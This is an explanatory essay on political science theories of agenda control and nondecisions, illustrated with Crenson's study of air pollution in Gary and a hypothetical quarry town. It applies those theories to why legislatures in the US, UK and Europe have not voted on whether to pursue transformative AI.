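# Nondecision and agenda control: why legislatures have not voted on whether to pursue transformative AI

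## How political scientists explain issues that never reach a vote

Agenda control is the power to decide which questions a governing body takes up. Political scientists began to study it closely in the 1960s, after a dispute about who really ran American cities, because voting records cover only the questions that reached a vote. Many other questions end as nondecisions, in which somebody, or the ordinary working of the system, stifles a demand for change before it reaches the body that could decide on it.

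Legislatures in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have passed many rules on how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. They have hardly ever voted on whether society should pursue transformative AI, meaning AI with effects at least comparable to those of the industrial revolution. It is unclear how much the theory of nondecisions explains this, because there are also more ordinary explanations. Voters may not have asked for a vote, lawmakers may have been genuinely uncertain, legislatures are slow at most things, and private research does not ordinarily need a vote to go ahead.

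The theory is easiest to follow in a small place, such as a hypothetical town of 20,000 people whose largest employer is a quarry. In ten years the council has voted fourteen times on quarry business, including blasting hours, truck routes, dust screens and a fund for cracked walls. The pit has moved closer to the houses every year, but the council has never voted on whether it should keep growing. Ordinary explanations are possible here too: people may like the jobs, it may be that nobody knows what the blasting does to the wells, the council meets once a month, and the company owns the land.

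### The dispute over who governs

C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that a small group at the top of business, government and the military made the important decisions in the United States, and that their failures to act often had larger consequences than their actions. Floyd Hunter had described a similar group in a city of half a million in *Community Power Structure* (1953). The city's leading men used their influence to "keep down public discussion" of anything their own circle had not approved. Steven Lukes's *Power* (2005) recounts the debate that followed and takes a side in it.

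Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, replied in 1958 that neither author had seriously tested his claim against cases. To show that an elite rules, Dahl wrote, a researcher needs a well-defined group, a fair sample of key decisions on which that group wanted something other groups opposed, and evidence that the group regularly got its way. For *Who Governs?* (1961), he studied New Haven, Connecticut, himself, reconstructing decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He scored a success for anyone who initiated a proposal that passed or vetoed someone else's, and a defeat for anyone whose proposal failed. He considered the people with the highest share of successes the most influential. Different people were most influential in different areas, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city, a finding known as pluralism.

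The method is attractive because it could have produced the opposite result. Lukes, though a critic, grants that if one group had won everywhere, the same scoring would have revealed an elite. Nelson Polsby, who worked in Dahl's tradition, thought open conflict was the closest thing in politics to an experiment, because it visibly tests the parties' strength against each other.

A researcher using Dahl's method in the quarry town would record who won each of the fourteen votes. Suppose the company won five, a residents' association six and the truckers three. The researcher would correctly conclude that nobody dominated those votes, but the growth of the pit would not appear in the table, because no one ever moved a motion about it. Dahl left such things out because, in his view, "a political issue can hardly be said to exist" until it has the attention of a good part of the politically active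 class, and a researcher who looks for issues beyond that line has to decide for himself what the town ought to be arguing about.

### Nondecisions and their forms

E. E. Schattschneider had made the opposing case a year before Dahl's *Who Governs?* came out. In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), he wrote that every political organization favours some conflicts and suppresses others, which he called the mobilization of bias. As he put it, "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz built on this idea in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They argued that A has power over B both when A wins a contested decision, as Dahl held, and when A works to sustain values and procedures that keep B's issue out of public debate.

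*Two Faces of Power* makes the case with Dahl's own evidence. New Haven's business leaders mainly wanted low taxes, and Dahl reported that mayors kept their confidence by appointing businessmen to the city's Board of Finance. Yet he did not examine the Board's decisions or how they affected the public schools. He also described the Citizens Action Commission, a group of prominent citizens that neither initiated nor vetoed the mayor's redevelopment proposals, and he took this as a sign that it had next to no power. *Two Faces of Power* points out that the commission might as plausibly have been so powerful that the mayor "ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with." The record of decisions fits both readings equally well, so counting more decisions would not show which is right.

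Bachrach and Baratz defined a nondecision differently at different times. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they described a practice of limiting decision-making to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They distinguished this from deciding not to act. A council that debates a limit on quarrying and shelves it has made a decision. In a nondecision, the prevailing values and rules keep a grievance from ever coming before the council, without anyone having to act at the time.

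Bachrach and Baratz tightened this definition in their 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, where a nondecision is a decision that results in the "suppression or thwarting of a latent or manifest challenge" to the decision-maker's values or interests. Lukes quotes the stages at which a nondecision can block a demand: before anyone voices it, while it is still covert, before it reaches the body with authority over it, or, failing all that, when officials carry out whatever the body decided. The last stage stretches the term, since a vote has taken place by then. It is closely related to policy drift, in which a law's effect changes because its text is left alone while circumstances change.

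Critics had pushed Bachrach and Baratz towards the narrower definition by objecting that a nondecision is a non-event, which nobody can observe. In their 1963 article, Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a nondecision is invisible but held that researchers can observe both the grievance and the bias acting on it. The narrower definition makes research easier still because it requires an identifiable act by an identifiable person. However, it leaves out cases where the rules alone excluded an issue, and those may be more common. Scholars long disputed whether either version can meet a strict standard of proof, and the main early contribution was Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two Indiana cities.

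The acts themselves fall into a short list, which Knowt's *Power and Powerlessness*, a set of student notes on a later book in this tradition, gives in convenient form. Each has its counterpart in the quarry town:

- Intimidation covers force and the threat of sanctions. A foreman mentions to an employee with a petition that the company is reviewing staff numbers.
- Co-optation means drawing a challenger in. The company offers its loudest critic a seat on a liaison panel whose remit is dust and noise.
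- Appeal to existing rules needs no new act of hostility. The council clerk rules a motion on the pit's growth out of order, because land use belongs to a planning subcommittee.
- Changing the rules comes into play when the existing ones fail. Residents find that a petition can force a debate, and the council raises the number of signatures from 50 to 1,000.

The clerk and the subcommittee are gatekeepers, people or bodies that can refuse to let a proposal go forward. Scholars of legislatures use the term "negative agenda control" for the power to keep a proposal that might pass from reaching a vote, and they have built formal models of it.

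Even without any of these acts, people may stay silent because they expect to lose. Bachrach and Baratz took their example from a study of a small rural town given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept them to themselves, knowing that the town held to rural values, settled everything by unanimous vote and had laymen in its leading posts. No one had ruled against the administrators, but they judged, correctly in Bachrach and Baratz's view, that the town's leaders could and would use their position against them if they spoke up.

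Carl Friedrich, a political theorist, called this the rule of anticipated reactions, and it can hide weakness as easily as strength. A president who sends Congress only bills it already likes will see them all pass without having shown any power over Congress. In the quarry town, the evidence would be a councillor who drafted a motion, never introduced it, and can explain clearly why. That explanation would not be in the minutes, so someone would have to interview people who said nothing at the time.

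Sometimes an issue that has been kept off the agenda reaches public debate anyway, as the demands of Black Americans in the South did in the early 1960s. Bachrach and Baratz, who had that case in mind, expected defenders of the existing order to respond by using the mobilization of bias directly and consciously, where before it had worked without deliberate effort. If they are right, the period just after an issue emerges is a good time to study methods of exclusion, because those that left no trace while unchallenged become visible.

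Not every absent issue has been suppressed. The encyclopedia entry *Nondecision Making* notes that some issues stay off an agenda because they threaten somebody, and others because they lose the competition for limited space. Checking what else the council discussed would help to tell these apart. If it spent two evenings on the colour of the park benches, for example, it had time to discuss the pit.

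The other limit, which Bachrach and Baratz set themselves, is that there must be a grievance, open or covert. If a researcher finds none, they wrote in 1970, the presumption must be that people agree with the way things are, "in which case nondecision-making is impossible." They worried that power might itself produce such agreement, and remarked that perhaps only a philosopher could analyse the problem.

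### Power over what people want

In the first edition of *Power* (1974), Lukes distinguished three views of power. He called Dahl's approach one-dimensional because it covers only who wins open conflicts, and Bachrach and Baratz's two-dimensional because it adds control of the agenda. His own three-dimensional view adds the power to shape what people want. Lukes argues that A can exercise power over B by getting B to do something B does not want to do, but also by influencing what B wants, and that power is most effective when it stops conflict from arising. This kind of power can work through control of information, the mass media and upbringing. People then accept their position because they can imagine no alternative to it, think it natural, or value it.

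In Bachrach and Baratz's account of agenda control, the excluded people have a complaint but cannot get a hearing. In Lukes's account, they may have no complaint, even though the arrangement harms what he calls their real interests. He says these interests are for the people themselves to identify, by what they would choose with relative autonomy, independently of the power in question. His claim is therefore a prediction about how people would behave under different conditions, and he insists that evidence can refute it.

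Lukes also made a less contentious change. He thought Bachrach and Baratz had focused too much on individual decisions, since institutions can keep an issue off the agenda through routines that nobody chose for that purpose. Suppose the quarry town's permit form has boxes for hours, noise, dust and truck movements, and the council discusses only what is in the boxes. The form protects the quarry, though no one designed it to, because it has no box for whether the quarry should operate at all. This part of Lukes's argument does not depend on a theory of real interests.

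The idea that power can shape what people want drew heavier criticism. Polsby had objected, before Lukes wrote, that if analysts may decide what people's "real" interests are, they can dismiss any disagreement as false consciousness, and then no evidence counts against the theory. Dahl had granted that an elite might shape opinion so thoroughly that "a kind of false consensus" would exist, but he still wanted concrete decisions as proof. Some democratic theorists also held that low public participation can be a sign that people are broadly satisfied and trust their government, a view that Cobb and Elder (1971) describe and criticize.

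People may also stay quiet for other reasons. Lukes reproduces the sociologist Charles Tilly's checklist of reasons why subordinate groups comply. They may be resisting covertly, getting enough in return to put up with the rest, or lacking the means to rebel, among other possibilities. Lukes accepts that several of these can be true at once. Any of them would leave the quarry town's agenda just as empty, but only some involve a difference between what people seem to want and what they really want.

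The best-known field test of the three dimensions together is John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness*, a study of a poor mining valley in the Appalachians. Gaventa asked why people in a place of glaring inequality seemed so quiet. He concluded that, over time, elites had won the decisions over resources, kept key issues off the agenda and instilled a sense of powerlessness. Decades later, in *Beyond the Prepositions*, Gaventa (2020) reported dozens of examples of organizing and resistance in the valley that he had missed or that had emerged since. He also cited the anthropologist James Scott, who had argued that the original book underplayed resistance. Some of what had looked like acceptance was evidently a grievance Gaventa had not found, which moves part of the case from Lukes's account back to Bachrach and Baratz's. An apparent absence of protest is therefore weak evidence of consent,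 manufactured or otherwise, unless researchers have looked hard for protest.

A fair test of Lukes's claim in the quarry town would give residents an independent map of where the pit will be in twenty years and a credible promise that nobody will lose a job for voicing an opinion. If they still do not mind the pit, the consensus was probably real. If many of them turn out to have been angry for years, the problem was that they could not get their grievance onto the agenda. Shaped preferences are the better explanation only if residents who had sincerely approved change their minds and the company had been their main source of information.

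### How issues reach the formal agenda

In a second literature, political scientists try to explain why any issue gets through, since governments can attend to very few problems at once. They distinguish the public agenda, the issues people discuss as matters for government, from the formal agenda, the items a decision-making body has scheduled. Mallinson (2024), in *Day 14*, a set of lecture slides on agenda setting, calls these the systemic and the decision agenda, and adds that the boundaries move over time. The slides also quote another line of Schattschneider's, that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power." For example, when a quarry council chooses between two blasting schedules, someone else has already decided what the choice is about.

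John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the standard account of how issues reach the agenda. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a Brookings Institution review of the field, Signé (2026) traces it to an earlier "garbage can" model of organizations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move separately and meet more or less by accident. Kingdon kept this idea of separate movement and named three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should address. In the policy stream, experts and advocates develop proposals that are technically sound and feasible. The politics stream consists of elections, interest-group campaigns and the public mood. An issue reaches the agenda when the streams meet during a short "policy window," often because a policy entrepreneur, someone with a proposal and the persistence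 to push it, has been waiting for the chance.

In Kingdon's account, an issue can stay off the agenda without anyone suppressing it. The quarry's growth could stay off the council's agenda for ten years because no one had drafted a workable limit. Residents would worry and a sympathetic mayor would take office, but the policy window would close without a proposal to consider. A researcher following Kingdon would therefore ask what proposals existed, and when, before asking who had blocked them.

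A focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws attention to a problem, can open a policy window. If a blast at the pit brought down a garden wall on Sunday, the whole town would be talking about the pit by Monday, but it might still not be on the council's agenda. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that such events do not open windows automatically; much depends on whether the causes and harms are clear and whether organized groups are ready to use the moment. Later work in Kingdon's tradition also separates an agenda window from a decision window. The streams must converge once for an item to be scheduled and again for it to be adopted, and veto powers and the balance of seats between parties matter more for adoption.

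Kingdon's streams suggest constant movement, but most policy hardly changes for long periods. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain both this stability and the occasional sudden change. Their central idea is the policy monopoly, a settled group that controls how people understand an issue (its image) and which institutions may deal with it (its venue). Image and venue reinforce each other. If everyone sees the quarry as an engineering matter, the obvious place to send it is a subcommittee with an engineer on it, and the subcommittee's papers will keep describing it as engineering. Technical framing, which presents an issue as one for experts to manage and hides the choice among ends, is one of the stronger supports for a monopoly.

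Outsiders can break the arrangement by attaching a new image to the issue or by "venue shopping," which means looking for a more sympathetic body with authority over it. Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case is American civilian nuclear power. After the war, a single commission, a single joint committee of Congress and the industry controlled policy, and nuclear power had an image of cheap and clean electricity. From the late 1960s, critics spread an image of danger and took their case to courts, licensing hearings and other committees, and the monopoly collapsed within roughly a decade. In the quarry town, a researcher would look for the week when the local paper stopped writing "jobs" and started writing "the pit behind the school," then check whether the county health board or a judge took an interest soon after. Years of little change followed by rapid change within a few months would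 support Baumgartner and Jones's account over the view that policy changes gradually.

Control over the order of business can matter as much as control over the venue. Signé describes research by Johannesson and Qvist on how policy entrepreneurs arrange a decision process to suit themselves. The entrepreneurs regulate who takes part, narrow the scrutiny of controversial aspects, and advance a proposal in small steps, so that decision-makers commit to each piece before the whole proposal is politically visible. The quarry company could ask for twenty metres a year. Councillors who would have refused two hundred metres would approve ten small permits that add up to that distance, without ever considering the total.

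In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argues that business influence depends heavily on how much public attention an issue gets, and much less on how much money a firm has to spend. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject that interested managers greatly but voters very little. Managers mostly got the rules they wanted, because politicians and journalists deferred to their expertise and much of the work took place in informal groups where business was well represented. When voters do care about a subject, parties have a reason to compete over it, and the same lobbying has less effect.

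Quiet politics differs from a nondecision because decisions do get made, but where few people are watching. No one needs to have caused the inattention. In the quarry town, a technical working group, half of it company staff, would write the blasting standards every March, and the council would adopt them without debate. The town could test Culpepper's account after the wall comes down. If the account is right, the company should start to lose once six hundred people are in the public gallery, even though the company and its budget are the same. If the company still wins, or the motion still cannot get onto the order paper, low attention was not what had kept the question away, and the researcher should look for another explanation, starting by interviewing the clerk.

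## How to show that an issue was kept off the agenda: air pollution in two Indiana cities

Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring steel cities in north-west Indiana. In the 1940s they had similar kinds of residents and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to control its air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. Matthew Crenson studied why Gary took thirteen years longer. His research began as a University of Chicago dissertation on "non-issues" in city politics and became *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the best-known attempt to explain why an issue did not come up.

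### Why Crenson compared two cities

A political scientist usually starts with a decision and works backwards to the people who influenced it. For most of the period there was no decision in Gary to start from, so Crenson used East Chicago as evidence of what Gary might have done. He first had to consider simpler explanations, since dirtier cities might act sooner, or certain kinds of residents might be quicker to demand clean air. According to Lukes's detailed account of the book, Crenson showed that neither pollution levels nor the social make-up of the population could fully explain why some American cities took up the problem and others ignored it.

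Gary and East Chicago differed in their industry and politics. U.S. Steel had built Gary and was responsible for its prosperity, and the city had a strong party organization. East Chicago had several steel companies, none as dominant as U.S. Steel was in Gary, and it had no strong party organization when it passed its air pollution ordinance.

Crenson argued that U.S. Steel affected the outcome in Gary at every stage. For a long time nobody raised the issue because people expected the company to object, which is an example of the rule of anticipated reactions. In Crenson's words, the company's "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" was enough to keep the issue from emerging. When activists did raise it, their attempts failed for several years. The company then influenced what the ordinance contained, although it seldom intervened directly in the city's deliberations.

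One activist remembered how hard it was to get U.S. Steel to take a position. Its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible, but the company never did anything for or against an ordinance. "If only there had been a fight," he said, something might have come of it. An open refusal would have given the activists an opponent and the newspapers something to report. U.S. Steel would not have appeared in Dahl's count of victories and defeats, because the company neither proposed nor vetoed anything.

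The issue finally emerged largely because the state or federal government was threatening to act. That fits the idea that U.S. Steel's reputation had been the obstacle, since it presumably counted for less in Washington than in Gary. But it doesn't prove the idea, because the two cities differed in at least two relevant ways, and a comparison of two cases cannot separate their effects. Gary's residents may also have thought dirty air was worth tolerating because so many jobs depended on one employer.

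### What the comparison of 51 cities found

Crenson therefore tested his ideas using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, which the sociologists Peter Rossi and Robert Crain had helped him obtain. For each city, he compared how much of an issue air pollution had become with industry's reputation for power, industry's public stance on pollution and the strength of the local party organization. Lukes reports the results as tendencies, summarized below.

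| Condition in the city | Effect on the pollution issue | Crenson's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Industry has a reputation for power | The issue tends not to flourish | People anticipate industry's opposition |
| Industry stays silent about dirty air | The issue is less likely to survive | Activists have no open fight to build on |
| The party organization is strong | The issue grows less | Clean air does not yield the specific benefits that party machines seek |
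| Industry has a reputation for power and the party is strong | The issue does better than the party's usual effect would suggest | The party wants influence with industry and can use the issue to get it |
| Business development is a local concern | Leaders tend to ignore pollution | Promoting one issue can drive out another |

Gary had both a powerful industry and a strong party. If the pattern across the 51 cities applied there, the party organization should have helped the issue advance. The party is therefore a poor explanation for Gary's delay, and U.S. Steel probably accounts for more of it.

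Crenson also offered an explanation in which no one suppresses the issue. The costs of pollution control fall on a few companies, which have good reason to resist, while the benefits are spread so thinly that few people will work hard for them. This probably explains why the push for clean air was weak in many cities, but not why Gary and East Chicago differed, because costs and benefits were distributed in much the same way in both.

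Interviews about who is powerful measure what people believe. Pluralists had long complained that such beliefs are poor evidence of who holds power, but the complaint has less force here because Crenson's argument is about the effects of the belief itself. A more serious problem is that an industry with a reputation for power is often the main employer, so it is hard to tell from the interviews whether people feared the company or feared losing jobs. Lukes, who admires the study, acknowledges that his reading assumes cleaner air would not have meant higher unemployment.

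### Objections to the study of nondecisions

Some political scientists thought the whole line of research was a mistake. Nelson Polsby pointed out in 1963 that for every event, infinitely many things do not happen, so a researcher needs a way to choose which ones matter. He was willing to count outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted and did not get, but he objected to outside observers drawing up their own list, because they would tend to find that the community had suppressed whatever they themselves cared about.

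In 1968, Richard Merelman preferred the pluralists because they had "studied actual behavior, stressed operational definitions, and turned up evidence." He and other critics thought the rival approach could not be disproved, because a researcher could count agreement as well as conflict as a sign of power. Bachrach and Baratz conceded in a letter that year that if everyone in a community held the same beliefs, no one could tell whether the consensus was genuine.

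Wolfinger (1971) made the fullest attack on the idea of nondecisions in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*. He argued that the idea rested on unrealistic assumptions about political life, that the necessary data were hard or impossible to get, and that even the available data could not support sensible conclusions about who held power. He thought political scientists could study the useful parts, such as the effects of different forms of city government, without talking about nondecisions.

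Wolfinger also saw a problem with guessing what people would have done. Suppose a theory predicts that people in a certain position will demand clean air if nobody interferes, but they do not. Either someone exercised power over them or the theory was wrong, and he thought a researcher could not tell which. In Gary, a researcher could not tell from silence alone whether residents were afraid of U.S. Steel or cared more about their wages than about clean air.

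He added that nobody had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions, not even Bachrach and Baratz, who introduced the term. That was too strong, since in 1970 they had published a study of poverty and race in Baltimore. It described how the mayor and business leaders had used appointments and task forces to deflect the demands of Black residents. But even Lukes, who sided with Bachrach and Baratz, found the study thin because it examined only individual decisions.

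### Replies to the objections

Frederick Frey commented on Wolfinger's article in the same issue of the American Political Science Review (1971), and Wolfinger replied. Frey complained that debating points were obscuring the important questions about power. He proposed that researchers look for missing issues where something people openly value is very unequally distributed and those who get less of it are not trying to change that. This largely answers Polsby's objection, because the community, not the observer, sets the standard, but it does not answer Wolfinger's, because people may have good reasons of their own for not trying.

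Lukes first replied that although it may be difficult or even impossible to show that someone exercised power in a given case, it does not follow that no one did. He then argued that every claim about power, including Dahl's claims about New Haven, involves a guess about what would otherwise have happened. If two sides fight over a proposal, it is easy to see what the loser would have done. Without a fight, the researcher has to find other grounds for saying that people would have acted differently, and must also identify the mechanism that stopped them.

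Lukes thought Crenson had done both. It is reasonable to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, and the comparison with other cities showed that similar people did act where industry was less intimidating. The mechanism was U.S. Steel's reputation combined with its refusal to take a stand. Lukes thought this mechanism was observable despite the company's inaction, because failing to do something can have definite consequences if doing it would have changed the outcome.

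Lukes accepted that Gary was an unusually easy case, because hardly anyone disputes that being poisoned is bad. In harder cases, he suggested looking at what people do when power over them weakens, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when they get a chance to escape it. His example of escape was the mass conversion of Untouchables in India to religions that promised equality. People who truly accepted the caste system would have had little reason to convert. He conceded that such evidence is always indirect and never conclusive.

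He also discussed two complications in deciding how much blame to assign. The first is whether the powerful party could have known about the harm. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if it never checked for side effects, because it could have checked. Cigarette companies did not exercise that kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. The second is that an outcome can have two causes, each sufficient on its own. If a committee chair buries a bill that would have run out of time anyway, the chair has still used power, even though it did not change the outcome.

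John Gaventa dealt with the problem by following one place, a valley that crosses parts of Kentucky and Tennessee, over a long period. He recalled in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (2018) that he had first entered it almost fifty years earlier. His 1980 book starts with the arrival of industry and the making of a company valley, covers the rise and defeat of protest between 1929 and 1933, and only then turns to the issues and non-issues of contemporary local politics and to reform within the miners' union.

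The order matters because if people protested and then stopped after they lost, their later silence is poor evidence that they never minded. The researcher does not have to invent a grievance for them, because they once expressed one. However, what people want and much else can change in a valley in forty years, and Gaventa later found that the valley had been less quiet than he thought.

Interviews can also reveal some of what happened. Thomas Shriver, Alison Adams and Chris Messer studied a town with a polluting zinc smelter. *New Article Alert! Power, Quiescence, and Pollution* (Discard Studies, 2014) reproduces part of an interview with someone who had complained about contamination. A family friend who thought such complaints would harm the town refused to speak to the person for over a year. In this case neighbours silenced the complaint without any visible act by the company. A single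 account shows how silencing can work, but not how common it was.

### Later quantitative tests of agenda blocking

The power to block a proposal is easier to study in legislatures than in towns, because it is often in the written rules. Hamm (2019), in *An Assessment of State-Legislative Research*, describes a study by Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman of all 99 American state legislative chambers. They used surveys, including one of legislative clerks, to find out where the majority party could block bills in committee or on the way from committee to the floor. The majority party's roll rate, which is how often it lost a vote, was significantly lower where its leaders could block bills at both points.

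Chambers with strong blocking rules may differ from others in other ways, which limits what a comparison can show. Colorado provided a better test because voters, not legislators, changed the rules, reducing the majority party's power to decide what reached the floor of the state House. According to Hamm, Gary Cox, Thad Kousser and Mathew McCubbins found that the majority then lost more votes and that the legislation moved to the left. Evidently, some proposals that could have passed had not been reaching a vote. This is good evidence of negative agenda control over proposals that legislators were already prepared to support, but we can infer little from it about demands that nobody had put into a bill.

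Finger (2019), in *Interest Group Influence and the Two Faces of Power*, tried to measure both kinds of power in one study. She examined merit pay, which ties teachers' salaries to their students' progress and which teachers' unions strongly oppose. A federal programme had begun encouraging merit pay in 2010, so the idea was widely available. For each of the 50 states, Finger recorded whether anyone proposed a merit pay bill between 2011 and 2016 and, if so, how far the most successful one got. She used the unions' campaign contributions to measure their power in open contests and their membership rates to measure their power over the agenda.

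Unions with higher membership rates were more likely to get what they wanted at every stage, from blocking a bill's introduction to blocking its passage. Campaign contributions made no detectable difference. Finger suggests that groups often spend money defensively, where their influence is uncertain, while a group with enough allies in the legislature does not need to lobby them. The results are consistent with agenda control, but a state with many union members also has many voters who sincerely oppose merit pay, and legislators there who never introduced a bill may have been representing those voters.

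A proposal may sometimes fail without anyone having blocked it. Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen policy issues in Washington for about four years. According to a Cato Institute review of their book, they found that policy mostly stayed the same, with occasional large changes, and that few special interests bent it to their own narrow ends. If most proposals fail, the failure of any one of them is weak evidence that somebody stopped it.

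### Five tests for a missing vote

The dispute suggests five questions to ask about any issue that has not reached a vote, including whether to pursue transformative AI. None of the scholars above proposed them as a set. If there was no demand for action, the case is not a nondecision in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, whatever the other answers are. If the first four answers point to a nondecision but there is no good comparison, the claim that the issue was kept off the agenda is plausible but unproven.

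1. **Was there a demand?** Somebody must have asked for a decision, or have wanted to ask and be able to explain why they did not. Gary had activists who tried for years. A petition or a draft bill is stronger evidence than an opinion poll, because people can tell a pollster that something worries them without wanting a legislature to act on it.

2. **Was there a point at which a vote was possible?** There must have been a body with the authority to decide, time for it to do so and a proposal it could have adopted. After 1949 Gary's council could have copied the ordinance next door. This test helps to identify ordinary slowness. It also addresses the argument that private activity needs no vote: the steel mills did not need one to keep running, but the council could still have held one.

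3. **Did an identifiable actor or rule stop it?** The evidence should name a committee chair, a deadline, a feared employer or some other obstacle, and show how it worked. If two obstacles would each have been enough, both belong in the explanation. This is the hardest test for Gary, where U.S. Steel took no open action and the case depends on the activists' recollections and the pattern in other cities.

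4. **Who gained?** U.S. Steel had thirteen more years without local pollution controls than the steel companies in East Chicago. A gain of this kind supplies a motive, but it proves little by itself, since the absence of almost any law benefits somebody. It counts for more if those who gained knew what the delay was worth to them, or could have found out.

5. **Is there a comparable place where it was not stopped?** East Chicago is the main reason to believe Crenson. It also makes honest uncertainty a less likely explanation, because Gary's leaders could have known as much about smoke as their neighbours did. Where there is no similar place, the same legislature before and after a rule change may serve, as in Colorado. Neither comparison is easy to get right. As Shor and Kistner point out, a study of one legislature over time has to rule out everything else that changed, and a study of several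 has to isolate one rule among countless other differences.

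## What legislatures have and have not voted on

The five tests are based on the assumption that legislatures have not voted on the question at issue. That assumption needs checking for AI, because legislators have voted on AI many times, and by 2026 some were also debating superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains.

Votes can be classified by what would happen to the technology under each result. If companies would keep building more capable systems whichever side won, the vote was not about whether to proceed. Most votes on AI concern funding and promotion, rules on use, or safety and transparency duties for developers, and a vote on whether to proceed would be a fourth kind.

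### Money, use and developers' duties

Congress voted to fund and promote AI in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The act authorized roughly $6 billion over five years, mostly for research through the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, and listed continued American leadership in AI research among its purposes. It was part of the annual defence authorization bill, which Donald Trump vetoed over other matters, including the renaming of military bases. The bill became law on 1 January 2021, after the House overrode the veto by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. Because members were voting on the whole defence bill, these totals don't show what they thought about AI.

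The act defined AI broadly enough to include spam filters, and members had no alternative before them that would have stopped development short of some level of capability. This weakens the case that Congress voted to proceed, although its stated wish for the country to lead could be read that way.

Legislatures have voted on rules for the use of AI and on duties for its developers. In June 2026, Canada's House of Commons passed a bill to criminalize AI-generated sexual deepfakes (Global News, *House of Commons to rise for summer Thursday*, 2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to large developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act includes both rules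 on use and duties for developers.

Duties on developers can amount to a decision on whether to proceed if they are strict enough. In Sweden, *För en säker och hållbar AI*, a motion by Ali Elmi and fellow Green members of parliament, proposed independent safety reviews of the most powerful systems and an off-switch that always works. A law requiring such a switch would effectively ban any very capable system for which nobody knew how to build one, though the motion itself does not propose a ban.

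### A Pentagon committee on artificial general intelligence

The American law closest to the question of whether to pursue transformative AI concerns how AI is used. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The Defense Department's second-ranking civilian official and the country's second-ranking military officer co-chair the committee, and its other members come from the armed services and the Pentagon. It must meet at least quarterly. Congress is to receive a report by 31 January 2027, including an unclassified part open to the public, and the section expires at the end of that year.

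The committee must draw up a policy for the Pentagon's adoption of systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence." The section does not define artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. The committee must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and plan defences against their use of it. Finally, it must propose guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" in place, as far as practical, and consider how people could override the systems.

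Congress did not ask the committee whether the United States or private companies should pursue AGI at all. This is a clear case of technical framing, since the law treats the arrival of AGI as something for officials to forecast and manage. Another, innocent explanation is that Congress would naturally ask a defence committee about military consequences rather than other matters.

The recorded votes on the defence act may reveal little about members' views on section 1535. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act and describe it as one of the few bills Congress must pass every year. The House approved the whole act by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20. A member who disliked section 1535 would have had to vote against the whole act, unless the section had received a separate vote. The idea began as a standalone bill, *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604*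 (2025), which would have named the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

### Motions and debates on superintelligence

Legislators in several countries have come closer to the question of whether to proceed. On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords (2026) debated a question from Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, about what plans the British government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Hersey (2026) reported in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* that the minister said Britain would best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and deploying AI. The subject had reached the formal agenda, but as a Question for Short Debate, in which peers speak for a limited time and a minister replies, with no motion to vote on. That is weak evidence of suppression, because peers use short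 debates for all sorts of subjects.

In the Netherlands, Laurens Dassen, leader of the small pro-European party Volt, asked the lower house for something closer to a decision. His policy note of 18 June 2026 called for a worldwide AI coalition and a ban on AI that poses too great a risk to human dignity, according to the list of proposals on 1848.nl, a site that publishes parliamentary documents. It also proposed a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. In a September letter, reproduced in 1848.nl's *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026), the government thanked him for raising the subject and said the country should use the opportunities of AI while keeping control of its effects.

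Two days before Dassen's note appeared, Klos and Dassen (2026), in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen*, asked the government to take the lead in improving conditions for developing frontier AI models in Europe, including computing power, research and talent. The two positions show that a legislator can support AI development in general and oppose some of it, and they are compatible if the ban covers only the most dangerous systems.

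His proposals found some sympathy. Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI* (2026) reported that Henri Bontenbal, the Christian Democrat leader, supported seriously considering new rules. In October a large majority backed a motion from their two parties to keep generative AI away from primary school pupils, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer wil generatieve AI verbieden voor basisschoolleerlingen* (2026). That motion concerned the use of AI, and there is no sign that the house adopted the broader ban.

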